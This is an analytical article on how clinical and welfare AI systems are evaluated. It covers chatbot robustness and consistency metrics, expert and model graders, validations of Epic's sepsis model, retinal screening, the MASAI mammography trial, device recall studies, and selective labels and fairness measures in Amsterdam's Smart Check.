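Patients can benefit from a chatbot designed to require less of them. In a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients and sent a summary to the specialist they were about to see. Consultations were 28.7% shorter, and patients found it easier to communicate with their doctor. The chatbot asked the questions, so patients didn't have to know which details mattered, and a doctor made the decisions. However, shorter consultations don't show that patients' health improved.

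### Sensitivity to wording

In the Oxford study, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases often changed if the message mentioned that a friend or relative thought the symptoms were minor.

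Rabanser and colleagues measure this sensitivity by dividing a model's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum score of 1. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to reword the tasks. The newest models generally did somewhat better than older ones, but scores varied widely between models.

A ratio of average accuracies can miss many changes in individual answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 patients' questions correctly. After the questions are reworded, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong but gets 10 others right. Its accuracy is still 80%, so the ratio is a perfect 1, even though 20 patients would get good or bad advice depending on the wording. A better test would collect, say, five versions of each question from people with different levels of education and health knowledge. The provider would then report both the average and the share of cases in which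 all five versions got a safe answer.

### Repeated runs

If a system succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row and an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs. A vendor can therefore describe the same system as nearly perfect or as failing more often than not, depending on whether it requires one success in eight runs or eight.

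Whether average accuracy is enough depends on how a system is used. If a system is right 90% of the time, a patient who asks one question has a 90% chance of a good answer. A hospital that uses it to check a patient's medication every night for eight nights needs all eight checks to be right. If each check has an independent 10% chance of failing, only about 43% of patients get eight correct checks. If the failures always fall on the same 10% of patients, the other 90% do. A test that runs each case once can't distinguish between these two patterns of failure.

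The number of runs also affects the consistency score (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate. If testers estimate p from K runs, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. With five runs, a task that the system completes at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Scores based on different numbers of runs therefore cannot be compared without a correction.

Consistency of outcome is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose, in four groups:

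| Group | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions, take them in the same order and cost the same | Outcomes varied considerably even in the newest models. Agents chose similar actions but often in a different order. |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but less well with rewording. |
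| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matched accuracy better in recent models. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved on customer service tasks but not on general ones. |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the commonest breach. |

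Predictability includes both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the two are easy to confuse. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. For a hospital that wants to send doubtful cases to a person, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is more useful, but recent progress on it was uneven.

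The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a breach and its average severity, where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor breach in 4%, so a hospital would need to see the serious breaches separately.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for systems that act alone. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful if someone checks its work, but would be unacceptable otherwise.

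These findings also depend on the quality of the tasks. In one benchmark, 24 of the original 50 airline customer service tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and the researchers excluded them.

### How far experts agree on open answers

Someone has to judge whether a free-text answer is good, and clinicians often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate a language model's replies to mental health messages. The psychiatrists used the same scoring guide and had practised with it, but their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, so most of the variation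 had other sources.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different but coherent priorities. One put immediate safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background.

For comparison, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha, for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. If the psychiatrists' disagreements were random, a provider could reach a reliability of 0.80 by averaging more of them. With r for the agreement between individual raters, the average of k raters has a reliability of

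k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This would take 10 psychiatrists at the upper figure and 42 at the lower one. But the disagreements were systematic, so an average would mostly reflect which schools of thought the panel included. It would be better to ask narrower questions, such as whether a reply to a suicidal person included a crisis number, and to report the remaining disagreement. A study of three psychiatrists in one field can't show how much experts agree on other matters, such as drug doses, where agreement is probably much higher.

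Many evaluations don't report enough information for readers to judge the graders. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this share may not be typical.

### What a model adds and hides as a grader

Developers increasingly have a language model grade the answers because clinicians' time is expensive. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each of 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks replies against them. This makes it practical to test thousands of answers after every update, and the specific criteria leave less room for the grader's personal views. But OpenAI's own model is grading OpenAI's products along with its competitors'.

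The FDA's paper would require graders to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the foundation model, and Innolitics quotes it as applying this to graders that are language models too. This matters because a device and a grader built on the same model may share mistakes, such as an outdated dose limit, which even a very large test will not reveal. A grader from another company is safer, although models trained on similar texts can still make the same mistakes.

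Innolitics suggests that clinicians could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model could learn from these to grade the rest. This could work well for common errors but not for rare ones. If clinicians grade 1,000 chatbot answers and 1% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, their sample will include about 10 dangerous ones, and a grader that approved everything would agree with the clinicians about 99% of the time. If a better grader catches 8 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%.

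If that grader really catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, it will flag 80 dangerous and 495 safe answers among the full 10,000. The apparent rate of dangerous answers is 5.75%, almost six times the true rate of 1%. Clinicians can review the 575 flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they will miss the 20 dangerous answers that the grader did not flag.

A provider can measure the grader's sensitivity much more precisely by collecting or writing a few hundred dangerous answers and mixing them with safe ones. If the grader catches 160 of 200 dangerous answers, the interval narrows to about 74–85%. The dangerous answers should include the kinds of subtle errors the chatbot makes, because a grader that catches a tenfold overdose may still approve a plausible reply that tells someone with a serious infection to wait until Monday.

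## Testing in hospitals: new sites and patient outcomes

Clinicians or a second model can grade a chatbot's answers, but the grades don't show whether patients fare better when a hospital uses the chatbot. Researchers have studied that question longer for tools that read scans or predict illness. Their studies fall into a rough order, in which each kind tests an assumption behind the previous kind and usually costs more.

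| Type of study | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test: developers run the tool on stored records, often from the hospitals that supplied the training data | A first estimate of accuracy | Little, if the records already contain reliable answers |
| External validation: researchers run the finished tool on another hospital's records | Whether accuracy survives a change of patients, equipment and record-keeping | Access to that hospital's data, and a reference standard there |
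| Silent running: the tool processes live data, but staff don't see the output | Whether data arrive late, incomplete or in the wrong form, without any effect on care | Months of technical work with no benefit to patients |
| Prospective accuracy study: staff use the tool on new patients, and everyone also gets the reference test | Accuracy in the hands of ordinary staff, including failed attempts | Recruitment, and a reference test for every participant |
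| Randomised trial: chance decides which patients or wards get the tool | Whether the tool changes care or health | Often thousands of patients and years of follow-up |

Many tools come into use without a trial of their effect on patients' health, since a 510(k) clearance seldom involves one and some hospital software needs no clearance at all.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record systems to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The model turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Epic released the model without FDA authorisation, and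 hundreds of hospitals adopted it although few people outside the company had tested it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the results were as follows:

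| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Alerts for a random 18% would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The model therefore raised alerts for 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

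Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition, which he considers less useful to hospitals and patients.

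Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

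Epic had a stronger argument when it pointed to the 183 patients. A sepsis alert is useful mainly for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late, and a tool that finds many of them could be worth having even if its AUROC is mediocre. Whether 183 is enough depends on how much time staff lose on the other alerts.

### Predictions that came after the doctors had acted

A later study at the same medical centre shows how a poor early-warning model can look excellent. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77,582 hospital stays three times, each time leaving out more of the late scores.

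| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also preceded any order for sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score and trigger an alert that gave the doctor no new information. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the prediction.

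An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than random scoring, but the model was probably a little better than that. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without it typically stayed for more than three days, so their scores had far longer to rise. Sepsis is also harder to predict once doctors have spotted the obvious cases. Even so, the model gave Michigan's doctors little warning that they didn't already have.

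### The second version of the model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a collection of decision trees trained to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria instead of by billing codes, and each hospital can retrain it on local records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the original. The study tested the new version at four US health systems immediately after it went live.

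Two other groups ran it silently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues did so at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did so at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

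| | Four health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits and stays | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Did staff see the alerts? | Yes | No | No |
| Retrained on local records? | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUROC per patient stay | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 82% | 62% |
| Positive predictive value | 13–26% | 11% | 14.5% |

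The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 for the same patients at the four health systems. The leakage also seems much smaller. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, it held steady for scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures but dropped to 0.75 for those from before the first lactate test, another early sign of suspicion.

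A hospital still can't copy another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

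The mix of patients affects the AUROC too. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from very sick patients. Among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts on its wards.

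The definition of sepsis also affects measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same scores and obtained AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model all missed a patient's sepsis, the study would therefore count the model as correct. Live alerts can also distort the results, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then help classify the patient as having sepsis, making the alert appear correct. Running the model silently avoids this problem, which is the main reason to prefer silent running for measuring accuracy, although the four health systems found no rise in recorded sepsis after switching to live alerts.

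Tuttle and colleagues tested how a sepsis model's results depend on what counts as one prediction. They first used the usual method, which takes one score per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest in the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then repeated the analysis as a nurse might experience it, taking the highest score from the past two hours, every hour, and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

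Part of the reason is the length of stay, which this time favoured the model. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so their scores had little time to rise. The hourly result may understate how well the model can perform, because Tufts had not retrained it. The other two studies used retrained versions and obtained 0.75 to 0.86 when they checked each prediction against the next 4 to 12 hours. A hospital should ask for both kinds of figure, since the first indicates how many patients the model would find and the second how often it would interrupt people.

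Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one sounds, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. At Tufts, however, an eight-hour mute lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. Hospitals would be sensible to test the muting rule together with the model during silent running.

### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

None of these three studies tested whether the second version improves patients' health. The best evidence on whether such alerts help patients comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which used Epic's first version. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, summarises the results for 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For about half of them, chosen at random, staff saw a warning flag and the system notified a pharmacist. The median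 time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in this group and 3.0 hours in the other. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the rest.

This is surprising for a model that did so badly in Michigan. The emergency department may be an easier setting, or the pharmacist may have contributed more than the score, and the trial can't separate these explanations. Still, a tool's AUROC at another site, whether low or high, doesn't prove whether the tool helps.

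A trial that measured survival would have to be much larger. About 10% of the patients with sepsis at the four health systems died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in deaths from 10% to 8%, researchers would have to randomise about 6,400 patients with sepsis. At the rate of sepsis in those hospitals, that means monitoring nearly 200,000 stays.

Hospitals therefore often compare death rates before and after they introduce a tool. Dutta and colleagues cite one such study of the first version, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. They warn that better awareness may have added milder cases to the count. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* gives an example of how this can happen, in which the share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48% after the hospital introduced its system,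 while the share that an automated tool flagged as sepsis stayed at about 9.2%. Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients as having sepsis and 20 die. The next year it also codes 70 milder cases, of whom 3 die. The death rate falls from 20% to 13.5% without any change in treatment.

### Retinal screening in American and Thai clinics

IDx-DR's manufacturer, by contrast, had to complete a prospective accuracy study before the FDA authorised the system. Abràmoff and colleagues reported 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity in the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes.

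Because novices took the photographs, the trial could reveal failures that a test on stored images would have missed, but it didn't show whether anyone received treatment or kept their sight. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) compared automated examination with the usual referral to an eye specialist in a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to a specialist had an examination within six months. The 100% is partly due to the design, since the examination took place on the spot. But about 64% of those with an abnormal result then saw a specialist, which is also well above 22%.

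Google's retinal system performed well on stored images before it reached clinics in Thailand. In 2019 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on retinal photographs from about 7,500 patients in the national screening programme. It found about 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders found 73%.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google (2020) then observed nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics. It rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Some clinics had no room that staff could darken, and nurses in a hurry couldn't always retake a picture. Under the study's rules, a patient without a usable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. For that reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet also delayed results that the software could produce in seconds.

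A hypothetical example shows how much rejected images can matter. Suppose 1,000 patients attend, 5% have disease that needs referral, and 21% have no usable image. With 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity on the rest, the system flags about 68 people. The clinics also refer the 210 without a usable image, so about three-quarters of all referrals result from poor image quality, even though the system's accuracy on usable images is excellent.

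Rejecting blurred images was a reasonable safety measure, because a guess from one could miss disease, but the clinics couldn't meet the system's standard for image quality. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later ran a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retinal specialists who reviewed the images, and specificity was about 95% for both. The difficulties in 2020 were therefore no reason to abandon the system, but the retrospective test couldn't have predicted them.

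### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, a randomised trial of AI support in Sweden's breast screening programme, is the best example of stronger clinical evidence. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, with suspicious areas marked on the images. Radiologists still made every decision to recall a woman for more tests.

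| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. These early results couldn't show whether the arrangement was safe, because a radiologist working alone might find more small, slow-growing cancers and still miss some dangerous ones. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Many of these grow quickly or were already visible on the earlier mammogram.

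The researchers decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The results, published in January 2026, showed a rate 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its target because the whole interval was below a 20% increase. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes an increase.

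Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up should help to separate the two, but showing an effect on deaths would take many more years. Any reduction in work compared with double reading would not apply in the US, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

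MASAI shows that a large trial of clinical AI is feasible, at least where a national programme already invites women to screening, stores their images and records their cancers. But the main result came nearly five years after the first enrolment. A vendor may release several versions of its software in that time, so the result may not apply to the version a hospital buys.

### How many authorised devices have outcome trials

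Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to count how many other devices have such evidence. They searched for trials linked to every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), posted results for 12 and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three trials had a patient-centred main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and 25 had 500 or fewer participants.

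These counts are probably too low. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, then searched for publications that mentioned those numbers. A trial that an independent group starts after clearance will not appear in the summary. The researchers also ran an automated search for outcome studies by device name and manufacturer, but it could miss a paper that describes a product in general terms. They acknowledge that they could not access some FDA summaries and did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

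The census seems to have missed MASAI, the largest randomised trial in the field, even though its reference list includes one of the trial's early papers. MASAI tested Transpara in Sweden, and the FDA has cleared versions of Transpara. Yet the census lists only three trials for all radiology devices, and none that took place in a single country outside the US.

The figure of three is based on each trial's main outcome, so it leaves out trials that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome and can include trials that have no results yet. The paper describes 34 trials as prospective, but its own table lists four of them as retrospective. The census has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices have less evidence than others.

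Radiology also accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices but only 3 of the 34 with trials. About 10% of the remaining 298 devices had a trial. Some radiology software only removes noise from a scan or measures an organ, and testing its effect on survival would be a poor use of money. The case for an outcome trial is much stronger when a tool's benefit depends on how people respond to it, as with a sepsis alert, or when the tool replaces a human check, as in MASAI.

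The broad conclusion still holds, because even if the census had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that regulators require a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. A fixed number is a weak basis for the second requirement. Among 2,000 women in MASAI's control group, only three or four would have had an interval cancer, far too few to compare two ways of screening.

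### Recalls and missing clinical studies

If clinical testing catches faults, devices without it should be recalled more often. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically a little over a year after authorisation.

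| Clinical performance study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

More than half of the devices had a clinical performance study, whereas 2.5% of those in the census had a registered trial. The figures are compatible because a performance study can be an unregistered test of accuracy on stored images.

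The gap between 7.8% and 2.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware can overheat or break even if the algorithm is good. Devices with hardware may also have been less likely to have a clinical study, but for this to explain the whole gap, about 57% of devices without a study would need to contain hardware, compared with 5% of those with one. That large a difference seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

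Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian model to adjust for this and more than 30 other factors. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, overlap almost completely, at 1.6% to 16.8% without a study and 1.2% to 12.7% with one. For devices with missing information, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes both a lower rate and a much higher one.

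The paper still lists missing information as a factor associated with recalls, because it required only an 80% probability that the effect ran in the stated direction. That threshold is suitable for choosing what to investigate next, but too weak to support a claim that clinical studies prevent recalls. The model could also have hidden a real effect, because it adjusted for problems that users reported after sale. If poor testing leads to recalls through such problems, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

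*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis, found a stronger association. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled at least once, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The analysis adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for hardware. Publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these manufacturers to launch early. These companies may also sell more units and have larger departments for tracking faults, which would lead to more recalls even if their products were equally good.

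Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on someone noticing a fault. A retinal tool that misses 30% of cases may never be recalled. Devices without a published clinical study have a higher recorded risk of recall, and the reason matters less to a hospital choosing between products than to a regulator. The hospital can ask the vendor for the missing study, or test the tool on its own patients, without acting on the results, before staff rely on it.

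## Piloting systems that decide on welfare and public services

A hospital that tests a retinal tool can give every patient the reference test, including those the tool did not flag. A welfare agency rarely investigates every claimant, because an investigation costs money and can delay a payment that someone needs for rent. Agencies therefore learn the truth mainly about claimants their staff already suspected.

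The labels are also ambiguous. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in benefits in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP attributes £6.8 billion of this to fraud, £2.0 billion to claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion to officials' mistakes. It classes an overpayment as fraud when it suspects that the claimant meant to deceive. The auditor disputes part of this breakdown because DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits that DWP already has on record. A model trained on such labels would partly learn how officials assign blame.

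### Selective labels

The selective labels problem arises when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial.

Suppose a welfare agency has two districts, and 5% of claims in each are wrong. Caseworkers in district A investigate claims at random, while those in district B investigate only after a tip-off.

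| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims (unknown to the agency) | 100 | 100 |
| Claims investigated | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong claims found | 20 | 10 |
| Apparent rate if uninvestigated claims count as correct | 1% | 0.5% |
| Apparent rate among investigated claims only | 5% | 25% |

A developer who counts uninvestigated claims as correct will conclude that district A is twice as risky as district B. One who uses only the investigated claims will conclude that B is five times as risky as A. Both conclusions are wrong, although every label in the records is right. If the agency then sends more investigators to the district with the higher score, they will find more wrong claims there, which will seem to confirm the model.

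*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that data of this kind cannot establish a model's average error, or some of the differences between groups, without further assumptions. A common approach is to train a model on the investigated cases and use its predictions to fill in the rest. This works if investigated and uninvestigated claims with the same recorded details are equally likely to be wrong. Tip-offs violate that assumption because they contain information missing from the records.

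### Base rates and the cost of a random sample

Wrong claims are usually a small minority, so even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 applicants (2%) claim wrongly, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800. About six out of seven people it sends to investigators (86%) have therefore claimed correctly.

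The agency could truthfully call this system seven times as effective as random checks, which would find 2%. Its usefulness depends heavily on where the agency applies it. In 2024–25, 20% of the claims in one of DWP's targeted review programmes were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). At that rate, the same system would be right in two-thirds of the cases it flagged.

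If the agency also investigates a random 1,000 of the 8,860 unflagged people and finds 4 wrong claims, it would estimate that the system missed about 35 wrong claims and has a sensitivity of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 94%. To get this imprecise estimate, the agency would have to investigate 996 people who claimed correctly, which is more than the system wrongly flagged.

An agency can reduce this burden by using a lighter check for the random sample and paying people while it checks. It can also sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed claims are probably most common, and weight the results accordingly. The least burdensome option is to reuse an existing sample. DWP investigates random samples of claims every year to estimate its overpayments, and a similar agency could run a new model on those claims without acting on its outputs or investigating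 anyone else.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished magazine feature, contains the interviews. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. The tests did not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

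The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which scores applicants by adding up separate contributions from their characteristics, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the decision. Investigators could request bank statements and visit the applicant's home.

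Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### Group fairness measures and their conflicts

Before using the model on real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The journalists calculated four measures of fairness for the original model:

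| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people whose application needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

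Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures and better on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate under selective labels, since the agency needs to know only whether the flagged applications were sound. To calculate the false positive rate, it must also know how many unflagged applications were sound.

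The measures conflict when groups differ in how often their claims are wrong. For example, one group of 1,000 people might have 200 wrong claims and a second group of the same size might have 100. If a model catches 80% of the wrong claims in each group and half of its flags in each are false, it wrongly flags 160 of the 800 people with correct claims in the first group (20%) and 80 of the 900 in the second (9%). Equalising those two rates would mean giving up equal sensitivity or an equal false discovery rate.

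When groups differ in how often their claims are wrong, no model that wrongly flags anyone can be equal on all four measures in the table. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

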